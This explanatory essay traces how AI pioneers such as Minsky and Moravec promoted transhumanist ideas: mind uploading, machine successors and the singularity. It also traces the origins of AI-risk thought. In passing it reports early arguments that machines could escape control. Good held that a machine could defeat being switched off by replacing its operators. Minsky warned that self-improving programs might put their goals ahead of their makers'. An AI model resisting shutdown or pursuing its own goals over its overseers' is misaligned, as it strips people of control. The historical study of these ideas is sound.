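# AI and robotics pioneers who promoted transhumanist ideas

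## The main ideas and the question about origins

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing, death and fixed intelligence. Several of the people who did most to spread these ideas in the late twentieth century had established careers in computing and robotics. Marvin Minsky helped found the field of artificial intelligence. Hans Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University. Ray Kurzweil was an inventor before he became a forecaster, and Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University. Each publicly argued that minds could move into machines, that machines would succeed humanity, or that a technological singularity was near.

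These ideas overlap with AI risk thought, meaning arguments and research about advanced AI escaping human control or causing human extinction. Some people trace AI risk thought to scientists, and others trace it to a subculture of enthusiasts.

Neither answer fits neatly with the publication list at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, which includes Moravec's conference paper *The Age of Robots* (1994). The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 1st Extropy Institute Conference on TransHumanist Thought, or Extro '94 (pages 84 to 100). The Extropians were a mainly Californian, largely libertarian transhumanist group of the late 1980s to the 2000s, with a magazine, a mailing list and conferences. The paper has a standard reference and a notice about the dissemination of "scholarly and technical work". The listing is evidence of little more than Moravec's output, and nobody at the institute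 had to approve of the paper for it to appear there. But it does show that the roboticists and the transhumanists were not entirely separate groups.

### Uploading and succession

Mind uploading means copying or transferring the functional organisation of a brain into a computer, where the person is supposed to continue. It depends on the premise that a mind is a pattern of processing that could run on something other than living tissue. This belief was not unusual among people who built computers. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reports that participants at a workshop held by the Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992 generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates, though he notes that the workshop's title, "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", suggests where their sympathies lay. Someone can accept that a machine might have a mind and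 still reject the claim behind uploading, that a copy of a brain would be the same person as the original.

Machine successors are intelligent machines that take over from humanity as the main agents of civilisation, whether or not humans survive. The idea dates from the Victorian era. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on AI risk, compiled a timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). It begins with Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and wanted people to destroy every machine. Moravec called machine successors "mind children", a name that presents them as humanity's offspring and their takeover as closer to an inheritance than a defeat.

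### Explosion and singularity

An intelligence explosion is the rapid series of improvements that the statistician I. J. Good expected once a machine could design machines better than itself. Writers often use "technological singularity" for the same thing. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for instance, use both terms for a chain of events that leads fairly quickly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Vinge and Kurzweil, who did most to popularize the word "singularity", meant different things by it.

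For Vinge, the singularity is the point at which intelligence greater than human drives events, so that the old models stop working and the future becomes unpredictable. He listed several ways of getting there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He distinguished this from an older use of the word. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Without superhuman intellect, Vinge wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In his notes for a later *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he added that a singularity in mathematics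 is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there needs to become infinite.

Kurzweil (2006), writing in the magazine *The Futurist*, described the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly alters human life, and in which people combine their brains with their computers. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls acceleration the key idea. He predicts dates from an exponential trend he calls the "law of accelerating returns". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives the two best-known predictions: by 2029, an AI that can do everything a human can do, and by 2045, a billionfold increase in human intelligence through merging with machines. It also explains that the name "singularity" comes from the point at which a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it has gone to infinity.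 Here the function is the rate of progress. Strictly, an exponential curve has no such point, because it grows without limit but is finite at every date. Kurzweil's singularity is therefore a stretch of the curve that would feel vertical to the people living through it.

The two senses conflict over prediction. Kurzweil's view is that the curve continues through the event and one can extrapolate, but if Vinge is right, nobody before the event can say much about what comes after it, and people should not trust a figure such as "a billionfold". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of AI risk, noticed this confusion in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and sorted singularity talk into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The discussion site LessWrong assigns these to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. This division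 is slightly too neat, because Vinge quotes Good's argument at length and uses it as the mechanism behind his own event horizon.

A singularitarian is someone who thinks the singularity is likely and tries to bring it about or shape it. Kurzweil defines the term more broadly, as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

### Two accounts of where the worry came from

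In the scientific lineage, thinking about AI risk began with scientists such as Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Good, who saw the problem at the start of the computer age and whose remarks later researchers turned into a discipline. Burden and colleagues (2023) give roughly this account in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, though they concede that nearly everything before 2000 was extremely speculative. They write that in the 2000s Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the problem using decision theory and Bayesian probability, and that experimental work grew after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning. The chapter also includes Vinge and Kurzweil in the main history, although the astronomer Martin Rees placed them at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it.

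The subcultural lineage traces the same body of thought to transhumanists, Extropians and singularitarians, who argued about superhuman machines before universities took an interest. Critics of AI risk thought tend to like this account better than defenders do, but some of the evidence for it comes from Muehlhauser, who is sympathetic to AI risk thought. He ends his timeline at 1993 but adds that people proposed important new ideas in hundreds of discussions on the Extropians' mailing list, which began in 1991. He says that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later developed these ideas in public, but not which ideas they were. He also says that subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, which makes the claim hard to check for the years that matter most. His timeline up to 1993 lists mostly scientists and novelists, so the document supports the other lineage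 until the early 1990s and the subcultural one after that.

Histories of related subjects group people similarly. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) discusses Wiener and Minsky under "artificial life and consciousness" and gives transhumanism a separate row in the chronology. This is sensible for a chart, but it leaves no obvious place for someone who belongs in both rows.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

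The scientific lineage rests on a few works, including Turing's talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which he gave in 1951 on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers, and he concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". In another remark from that year, quoted by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, the species should feel greatly humbled, and he called this a new danger that can give us anxiety.

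Wiener, a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out a different worry in more detail. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*, grew out of a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from its past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it. Such a machine makes moves that its maker did not foresee, and it acts much faster than its maker can follow. By the time people understand what it is doing, the harm may already be done. So if they cannot interfere once it is running, they must be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable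 bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. A graver example was a machine trained on war games, which might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival.

The idea of runaway machine intelligence comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The argument's premises are modest, but they do not determine how fast this would happen. If the first redesign took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns would fit into two years.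 If each were harder than the last, progress could become very slow. Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

### What counts as mainstream

Anyone can check whether a scientist is mainstream by looking for a research post at a university or company, public funding, prizes, books from university presses, and peer-reviewed results. A person with several of these is mainstream. Turing, Wiener and Good easily qualify; Good gave his affiliations in his paper as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Minsky and Moravec also qualify.

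But a claim is not mainstream just because a mainstream person makes it. Minsky was among those who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which many historians treat as the founding event of artificial intelligence. Harris notes that Minsky argued in 1991 that some machines are "already potentially more conscious than are people", but could find no paper of his from the 1950s that explicitly claims artificial sentience is possible. Minsky's role in the Dartmouth workshop is evidence of his place in the field, but not of whether machines can be conscious. Similarly, NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored the symposium for which Vinge wrote his singularity essay. This was a form of public funding, but it did not test his forecast.

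Defenders of the scientific lineage do not always apply this rule to their own canon. Turing predicted in a radio talk that machines would take control. In his famous paper of the previous year, as Burden and colleagues point out, he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on thinking machines. Wiener's article was an essay for general readers of *Science*. Most of Good's paper is about meaning, recall and a theory of how brain cells form working groups, and its case for an intelligence explosion is an argument in prose. These were serious people in respectable places, but what they said about machines taking over was conjecture, as was what Moravec told the Extropians.

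### Expecting, welcoming and fearing

Much of the confusion about origins comes from not distinguishing between expecting superhuman machines, welcoming them and fearing them. A person can do any one of these without the others, so the first person to forecast machine rule was not necessarily the first to worry about it.

Wiener feared machines but did not expect superhuman ones soon. He thought that for a long time the brain would be better, at some level, than anything people could build. The danger he described requires only a machine that is faster than its owner and has the wrong instructions, not one that is cleverer. Kurzweil expects superhuman machines and mostly welcomes them, though he writes that he is still not "entirely comfortable" with all the consequences. Vinge expected them between 2005 and 2030 and listed human extinction among the possible results. Yet in the magazine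 version of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), the best outcome he can imagine is that humans "become their own successors".

Good's views are harder to classify. In 1959, according to Muehlhauser's timeline, he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The 1965 paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." By 1970 he was arguing that switching off the power would not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. In the same piece he judged that a world where humans had died out and unconscious machines carried on would be preferable to many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery.

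In a 1988 passage that Muehlhauser also quotes, Moravec expressed all three attitudes at once. He wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence and that even human-level ones would have enormous advantages in competition with people. He then argued for building them quickly, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would destroy a culture that had not grown capable enough to cope.

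## Marvin Minsky on replacing the brain and on machines with their own goals

Minsky also expected, welcomed and feared superhuman machines, but he expressed the welcome and the fear in separate texts. In the better-known one, the *Scientific American* article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) argued that people will eventually replace their brains with machinery and should be glad to do so. About ten years earlier, in an epilogue to a science fiction story, he had warned that a self-improving program might put its own aims before those of its makers.

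By then he was an established mainstream scientist. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Princeton in 1954, joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958 and co-founded its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory the following year, according to MIT News' obituary, *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88* (2016). He won the 1969 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his "central role" in creating and advancing the field. Patrick Winston's profile for the award, *Marvin Minsky*, adds that von Neumann and Wiener both supported his admission to a junior fellowship at Harvard. Wiener, who is counted among the founders of the scientific lineage, therefore helped launch Minsky's career. In his main book of theory, *The Society of Mind* (1985), Minsky proposes that intelligence emerges when many small agents work together, none of which is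 intelligent by itself.

### From worn-out organs to a copied brain

The article begins with ageing. Average lifespans rose from about 22 years in ancient Rome to 50 in the developed countries of 1900 and 75 in Minsky's day, but he thought the survival curve for each period ended sharply near 115. He attributed this to natural selection, which favours genes that produce many descendants early and does little for adults who have finished raising their young. One species of octopus stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, but removing a certain gland makes it keep eating and live twice as long.

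Minsky argued that curing diseases one by one would not lift the limit on human lifespan, because bodies also wear out. Every cell runs thousands of chemical processes that sometimes make random mistakes, and the body has no master plan to check itself against. A computer can keep spare copies of its critical programs and compare them. A species that protected its genes this way would stop mutating and lose the ability to adapt, so evolution presumably never produced one.

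The figure of 115 was already out of date when the article came out. Jeanne Calment was 119 at the time, and she died in 1997 at 122, according to the dates in *Cryonics* (2016), the magazine of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation. This barely weakens the argument, which depends only on medicine not having moved the limit, whatever its exact value.

Minsky's remedy is to replace the body's parts. He regards hearts as pumps and muscles as motors, and expects surgeons to learn to replace them all. He says the brain can't simply be swapped, because someone who received another person's brain would lose the knowledge and processes that made them who they were. He therefore imagines extending the brain gradually until every part has been replaced. As researchers discover what each region does, they would devise ways to extend it, and connect these additions through millions of microscopic electrodes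 in the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerves that joins the brain's two halves.

Minsky thought that to replace a brain, engineers would need to know how each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, relates those cells and how it responds to the electric fields, hormones and other chemicals around it. They would not need every detail, he argued, because biological systems have generally evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens inside their smaller components, and brains would not work if they had not. A replacement should therefore only need to copy each part's function well enough to have the same important effects on the other parts.

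This is a good argument that some level of detail can be left out, but it does not identify the level. The job is a thousand times smaller if one number describes a synapse well enough than if each synapse needs a thousand, and Minsky did not say which he expected.

### The arithmetic of the copy

He proposed to build the replacement with nanotechnology, by which he meant machinery that places each atom or molecule exactly where its designer wants it. If the brain has a trillion components, and a million construction machines each assemble a thousand of them per second, the job would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Elsewhere in the article he puts the number of synapses at about a hundred trillion, and assembling that many parts at the same rate would take roughly 28 hours.

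The discrepancy hardly matters, because he expected machines to be plentiful. If an assembler copies itself in a week, and every copy does the same, the population doubles weekly and passes a billion after 30 weeks.

Minsky also estimated how much a person knows. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and nonsense syllables, and then took memory tests. Nobody learned more than about 2 bits per second for any extended period. At that rate, someone learning for 12 hours a day would store 86,400 bits daily and about 3 billion over 100 years, less than a compact disc holds. Shakespeare's complete works, at 130 million bits, would take just over four years to memorise.

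Neither calculation covers the difficult part, which is getting a complete plan of the brain. The 17-minute estimate assumes that the builders already have one, as Minsky acknowledged in a parenthesis. The 3 billion bits are an estimate of what a person can learn and later reproduce. Even at one bit for each of a hundred trillion synapses, a description of the brain itself would be about 30,000 times as long. Minsky used the memory figure to show that the brain has more than enough room for a person's memories, and it is not an estimate of the size of an uploaded mind.

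### How the theory of mind supports the argument

Minsky rejected the claim, made by many philosophers, that a machine must always lack some vital ingredient, such as consciousness or a soul. He argued that their proofs assume what they set out to prove, a "magical spark that has no detectable properties". He thought existing machines lacked dozens or hundreds of ingredients, all of them ordinary. A typical program represented its knowledge in only one way and failed when that representation didn't work. People represent the same thing in several ways and switch between them, while other processes in the brain detect trouble and reformulate the problem.

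If this is right, no single component carries the self, and replacing one is more like replacing a heart valve than moving a soul. The brain might even tolerate an imperfect replacement. Minsky thought it probably stores each fragment of knowledge in several places and forms, so the rest of the brain could retrain a new part.

But a mind made of hundreds of different mechanisms is also very hard to understand, and Minsky admitted that researchers knew only a little about what each brain region does. Someone might be able to copy every synapse faithfully without that knowledge, but improving the brain, as Minsky wanted to do, would require it. He looked forward to "mind-children", a term he took from Moravec, that would think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would feel like a year to them.

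### Identity, scanning and chemistry

The weakest part of the case is the assumption that the copy would be the same person. Minsky treated identity as a matter of knowledge and processes, so a machine with all of yours would be you. He did not discuss what follows if somebody builds two such machines. The science journalist John Horgan, who spent a day with him in 1993, encountered a version of this problem. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, a profile he revised this January, Horgan (2026) reports that Minsky would have liked to try LSD or a religious conversion if he had a backup copy. A backup would preserve a Minsky who had never taken the drug, but it is less clear what it would do for the one who had.

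Minsky also told Horgan that he would love to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma feels when he plays, but doubted that he ever could, because he would need all of Ma's memories and would then become Ma and stop being Minsky. Horgan calls this an astonishing admission and concludes that minds are "irreducible and unknowable". Horgan's earlier version, *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)* (2016), said only that they might be.

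The stronger conclusion does not follow. Uploading requires the view that people are their memories and mental processes, and on that view, taking on all of someone else's would turn one person into another. The remark does raise problems for Minsky's other ideas. In his article, he asks readers to imagine a scheme that compiles two people's minds into one, and by his own reasoning the result would be neither of them. It is also unclear whether he would survive his own upgrade if the new brain ran a million times faster and had faculties that no human has had.

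Minsky spoke to Horgan of a brain scanner with a resolution of one angstrom, roughly the width of an atom, and in a talk on nanotechnology he expected tiny probes to enter the brain and download its knowledge. These were little more than hopes, and he described no instrument that could do either. Researchers have made some progress on the easier task of preservation, though this is still far from reading a memory out of the tissue. In 2016 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize to a team that had used chemical fixation and cold storage to keep the structure of a rabbit's brain nearly intact, and *Cryonics* reprinted the foundation's announcement.

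Minsky relied on the ideas of the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the word "nanotechnology" and proposed programmable "assemblers" that would build almost anything atom by atom, including more assemblers. In the summer of 1990 the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a debate about these ideas. Simson Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* collected objections from chemists at Minsky's own university. Robert Silby complained that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machine parts, although they vibrate and bend. Garfinkel wrote that a robot arm could easily pick up a single atom, because lone atoms stick to almost anything, but that letting go might take more energy than the machine had. He added that the machine could not see what it was doing, because visible light has a wavelength 50 to 100 times the size of a molecule and X-rays might break the machine apart.

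Drexler answered that chemists and physicists were the best people to criticise his proposals, but that as scientists they tended to ask what they could study today, while engineers asked what they could build tomorrow. Minsky replied in his nanotechnology talk, which he published as *Virtual Molecular Reality* (1995). He said that Drexler had calculated the quantum and thermal effects and found them mostly harmless, and that "most arguments against nanotechnology are arguments against life itself", because living cells are full of molecular machines.

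Cells prove that such machines can exist. But as Garfinkel had pointed out, proteins almost always do a single job and depend on random motion to bring molecules together. A general-purpose machine that could put any atom in any place would be different, and Minsky conceded that nobody had yet shown a foolproof way to build the first one.

### Drexler, Alcor and Max More

Minsky defended Drexler in a talk and also wrote the foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the book that introduced assemblers to the public. He called its thinking "technically sound", but he also warned that predicting technology more than about fifty years ahead is virtually impossible. He compared a long chain of forecasts to a very tall, slender tower, which nobody should trust unless each stage has several independent supports. He believed that Drexler had supplied them. Minsky's own article, which goes from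 assemblers to copied brains to minds a million times faster, gives fewer independent supports for its forecasts.

Minsky also supervised Drexler's doctoral thesis in MIT's Department of Architecture, according to MIT's catalogue entry for Drexler (1991). The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, wrote in its tribute, *Foresight advisor MIT Prof. Marvin Minsky (1927-2016)* (2016), that he had advised it from its earliest days and had previously advised its predecessor, an MIT study group. Garfinkel had come across the study group as a student and found that its members were computer scientists who assumed the devices would work.

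Minsky's reputation helped these ideas a good deal. The home-computing magazine *Compute!* (1987) presented the support of noted scientists such as Minsky as evidence that Drexler was not "a mystic on the fringes of modern science". But the acclaim it cited was for Minsky's work in artificial intelligence, which has no bearing on whether a robot arm can let go of an atom.

Minsky was also publicly connected with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Alcor, which stores such bodies, issued a statement three days after he died in January 2016, which *Cryonics* printed. Minsky had sat on Alcor's scientific advisory board and had signed an open letter by scientists in support of cryonics. At a 1997 Extropian conference, Drexler had given him the bracelet that Alcor gives to new members. Alcor would neither confirm nor deny that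 he had arranged to be frozen, and warned that none of these facts settled the question.

Max More, a philosopher who had founded the Extropy Institute, was president of Alcor at the time. More's website quotes Minsky as saying that there is a "dreadful shortage" of people who know so much and think so boldly, and that More is his "candidate for that post". The quotation is undated, and an ellipsis replaces the text that explained which post he meant. It is advertising copy, so it is much weaker evidence than a thesis record or a seat on a board.

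Minsky knew that some of this could embarrass his other causes. Near the end of the nanotechnology talk, he said that people could do little for now except preserve themselves cryogenically until downloading a brain became routine. Minsky, who had spent decades raising money for laboratories, then stopped, joking that he did so "for fear of scaring away" research sponsors in the audience.

### Three risks in an epilogue

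The warning appears in Minsky's epilogue to Vinge's novella *True Names*, dated 1 October 1984 in the online version. Most of the epilogue is about symbols and how people use things they do not understand. Minsky then predicts that programming as people knew it would end. Instead of writing detailed procedures, people would express their intentions through words, gestures or examples, and very large intelligent programs would work out the rest. He saw three risks in this.

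Minsky sees one risk in letting a servant choose the means. The more methods the servant can choose from, the more likely people are to discover too late that it has misinterpreted their goals, "perhaps even maliciously". He cites Faust and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Wiener had made much the same point in 1960.

Another problem is self-deception, and here Minsky's argument draws more on his own theory of the mind. People like to think that they know what they want and just cannot express it clearly. That assumes a self with unmixed wishes, which Minsky did not believe anyone has. If a mind consists of many agents with different aims, even a perfectly obedient program has no single set of wishes to obey. The theory that made the brain look replaceable thus implies that machines are harder to instruct.

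Minsky wrote that the "ultimate risk" arises when people design goal-achieving programs that increase their own powers through learning and "self-evolution". People will be tempted to do so to gain power and to avoid the effort of working out what they want. If the machines are that powerful, only "the slightest accident of careless design" would be needed for them to "place their goals ahead of ours". This argument combines Good's idea of a self-improving machine with Wiener's worry about purposes. The machine need not be hostile. In one of Minsky's examples, from a story by Jack Williamson, the robots want to protect people from themselves. In another, HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, decides that human beings cannot properly appreciate the mission they have given it.

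### Whether the two texts conflict

In 1984 Minsky worried about machines' goals and ours, and in 1994 he said that it made little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". He was blunter in 1993, when Horgan objected that science done by machines would not be human science. "You're a racist, in other words," Minsky told him. Horgan looked for signs of irony and found none. Minsky went on to say that people were just "dressed up chimpanzees" and ought to devote themselves to creating beings smarter than they are.

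The texts are compatible if they are about different machines. A person who replaces their brain piece by piece presumably keeps their goals, and calling the result "them" would be odd. The epilogue is about programs that people build as servants, which inherit only what somebody puts there. But in the article, Minsky moves from the first kind of machine to the second without acknowledging the change. He starts with people who repair themselves and ends with new minds that engineers design. He asks what these mind-children should know, how many there should be and who should decide their attributes. He does not ask what they will want, the question he had raised ten years before. When he concludes that robots will inherit the earth "but they will be our children", he assumes that this will turn out well.

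The danger Minsky did mention in 1994 came from people. He had presented his ideas to several groups and polled them informally, and at least three quarters of the audience seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether living 500 years would be boring, and what would happen if they outlived their friends. His scientist friends mostly wanted the extra centuries. Minsky wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous, because they had little to lose. He didn't report how many people he polled or how he worded the question, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion.

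A former associate had advised Horgan to ignore any outrageous remark that Minsky made fewer than three times. Minsky expressed enthusiasm for replacing human beings in the interview, the article and the nanotechnology talk, which meets that test, but he did not repeat the warning about goals in any of them.

The epilogue also did not propose any research on the problem. It ends with the fictional examples, the last of which is the villain of Vinge's own story. Minsky did not explain the omission in these texts, and his later remarks fit poorly with the obvious guess that he thought such machines were too far off to bother with. In an interview with *Discover* about his last book, *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he complained that no computer could answer questions about the stories in a first-grade reader. Yet he also thought that with five good programmers he could build the machine in his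 book within three to five years. It would acquire knowledge about its own thinking and so get better at solving problems over time, which makes it at least somewhat like the programs in the epilogue. He mentioned no danger from it, though the interviewer did not ask about any.

Money may have been part of the reason. Minsky told *Discover* that government agencies wanted to know exactly what a researcher would do in each month of a contract, and that he could not get support even for building something new. A more likely reason is that he feared stagnation more. He said in the same interview that the sun might die or people might destroy the planet, and that "our culture could disappear" without better physicists and engineers than humanity could supply.

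## Hans Moravec and Mind Children, 1978 to 1999

Minsky borrowed the term "mind-children" from Hans Moravec, who spent his career building robots that find their own way around. Moravec took his doctorate at Stanford University under John McCarthy, who had proposed the Dartmouth workshop with Minsky. His CV, Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec*, shows that he joined the university's Robotics Institute in 1980 and ran its Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005, with funding from the US Navy, NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It lists articles for *Extropy*, the Extropians' magazine, among the reports on sonar and stereo vision. University presses published his two books, Harvard releasing *Mind Children* in 1988 and Oxford releasing *Robot* in 1998.

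Minsky's case for replacing people drew on a theory of the mind. Moravec's began with years of waiting for a computer.

### A robot that took five hours to cross a room

The Stanford Cart was an electric vehicle shaped like a tall card table, with a television camera and a radio link to a large computer. In his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), Moravec reported that the cart had completed several 20-metre indoor courses. Each took about five hours and required three or four swerves.

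Moravec's *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* explains why the cart took so long. At each stop the camera slid along a track about half a metre long and took nine pictures. One program picked out about 30 distinctive patches, such as corners, and another looked for the same patches in the other pictures. Near objects shift more than distant ones when a camera moves sideways, so the size of the shift gives the distance. The nine pictures made 36 pairs, each of which gave its own estimate of the distance. Correct matches gave similar distances while wrong ones scattered, so the program took the distance where most of the estimates clustered. It then planned a path, drove the cart about a metre and started again.

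Outdoors, the Cart steered around two obstacles and hit a third. Harsh light spoiled its pictures, and the shadows shifted while it moved slowly forward. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec complained that he often needed hours to find out whether a change to his program had helped. Other ideas would almost certainly have improved the program but stretched a run to days or weeks.

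His laboratory at Carnegie Mellon later developed the occupancy grid, which divides the space around a robot into small cells and records how likely each one is to contain something. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 2*, he compared one of the Cart's 1979 maps with a map from 1997. Both were made from about 40 images, but the Cart's map was a set of scattered points and the later one was a dense grid.

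Moravec concluded from this work that seeing and moving are the hard parts of intelligence. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he noted that Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, yet no robot could see and pick up the pieces as well as an average person. He thought evolution explained this, because animals have been perfecting sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly without noticing. He therefore expected the quickest route to a thinking machine to follow the order of animal evolution, starting with robots that move around. He had already called the Cart "an evolutionary step on the road to intellectual development in machines" in his thesis.

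### From the retina to the brain

He also concluded that AI researchers were using computers that were far too weak. In the 1978 essay he estimated that human vision performs about 10,000 simple operations per second, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, then standard in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced the gap to a factor of about 100,000, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. A separate calculation, based on how many states a brain and a computer can switch between, gave a factor of about a million. He accused his field of sweeping the problem "under the rug", partly for fear of losing its funding. He compared AI with early aviation, where inventors struggled until they had strong enough engines.

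In the essay, Moravec predicted that in about ten years a million dollars would buy enough computing power to match a person. He was wrong by his own later estimate. In 1989 he rated supercomputers that cost at least $10 million as equal to the brain of a mouse. He had assumed that the cost of computing would fall a thousandfold in ten years, but by 1989 he thought this took twenty.

The 1989 figures come from *After Life*, an article Moravec adapted from *Mind Children*. He used the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, as his measure because biologists understood it fairly well and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye. Each sends a signal roughly ten times a second about a feature of its own patch of the image, such as an edge or a movement. A vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such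 signal, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions per second.

Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 10,000 to get one for the whole brain. He chose that number as a compromise, because the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. The result was ten trillion instructions per second, a million times the speed of a desktop computer. At a thousandfold improvement every 20 years, personal computers would reach that speed in 40 years, or around 2029.

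He revised the estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which he wrote for the *Journal of Transhumanism* at Nick Bostrom's invitation. This time he scaled up by volume alone, which raised the estimate tenfold to 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). His predicted date barely changed, because he now believed computer performance was doubling every year. He expected home computers to reach the new figure before 2030.

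The journal also published objections, with Moravec's answers. Robin Hanson (1998), then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, questioned in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* whether hardware was holding AI back. Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, questioned Moravec's use of the retina. He wrote that the retina is a flat, highly optimised piece of tissue, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. His own estimate, based on the number of links between groups of cortical neurons, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

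Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than cell count, because evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one large one. He admitted that the retina might be more or less efficient than the rest of the brain, so his figure could be too high or too low.

Such a hundredfold error amounts to fewer than seven doublings of computer speed, so it would add about seven years to the forecast if speed doubles every year, and ten years if it doubles every 18 months. As long as that growth continues, even a crude estimate of the brain's computing power gives a fairly stable date.

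Moravec also looked for support in chess. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, or one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as confirmation. But he had no independent measurement of how much of his brainpower Kasparov used. If Sandberg's figure were right, the fraction would be about one part in 3,000, which doesn't seem absurd either.

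### Whether computing power was the bottleneck

The more important assumption is that machines will become intelligent once their hardware is powerful enough. Moravec's evidence was that AI had stalled while its computers got no faster. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, because laboratories bought cheaper machines as prices fell. It then doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across country. He compared computing power to a flood that had covered the lowlands of arithmetic, had reached the foothills of chess, and within another half century would cover the peaks, which he labelled locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction.

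Hanson pointed out that if the pace of AI progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by firing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. He also thought the examples of chess, speech and image recognition were selective. Many AI researchers had avoided these areas because they seemed to need too much computing, and had chosen problems that seemed to be limited by a lack of knowledge, which a faster computer does not supply.

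Moravec conceded that the paper was popular writing. "I'm better at making up ideas than fighting for them," he wrote. He still defended them with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers, on the same budget, would have enough in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could complete the necessary trial and error by then. He also agreed that unconscious, intuitive intelligence needs an enormous store of knowledge as well as speed, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would gather that knowledge.

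This is a substantial concession, because it implies that the hardware argument gives only the earliest date at which a thinking machine would be affordable. The actual date depends on how quickly people can do the rest of the work.

### Four generations of robots

Moravec's forecast therefore depended on the robot industry. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he divided the industry's future into four generations of "universal robots", general-purpose machines that would run programs for physical work as personal computers run programs for data.

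| Generation | Years | Power (MIPS) | Animal comparison | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General-purpose perception, handling and movement |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Modelling the world |
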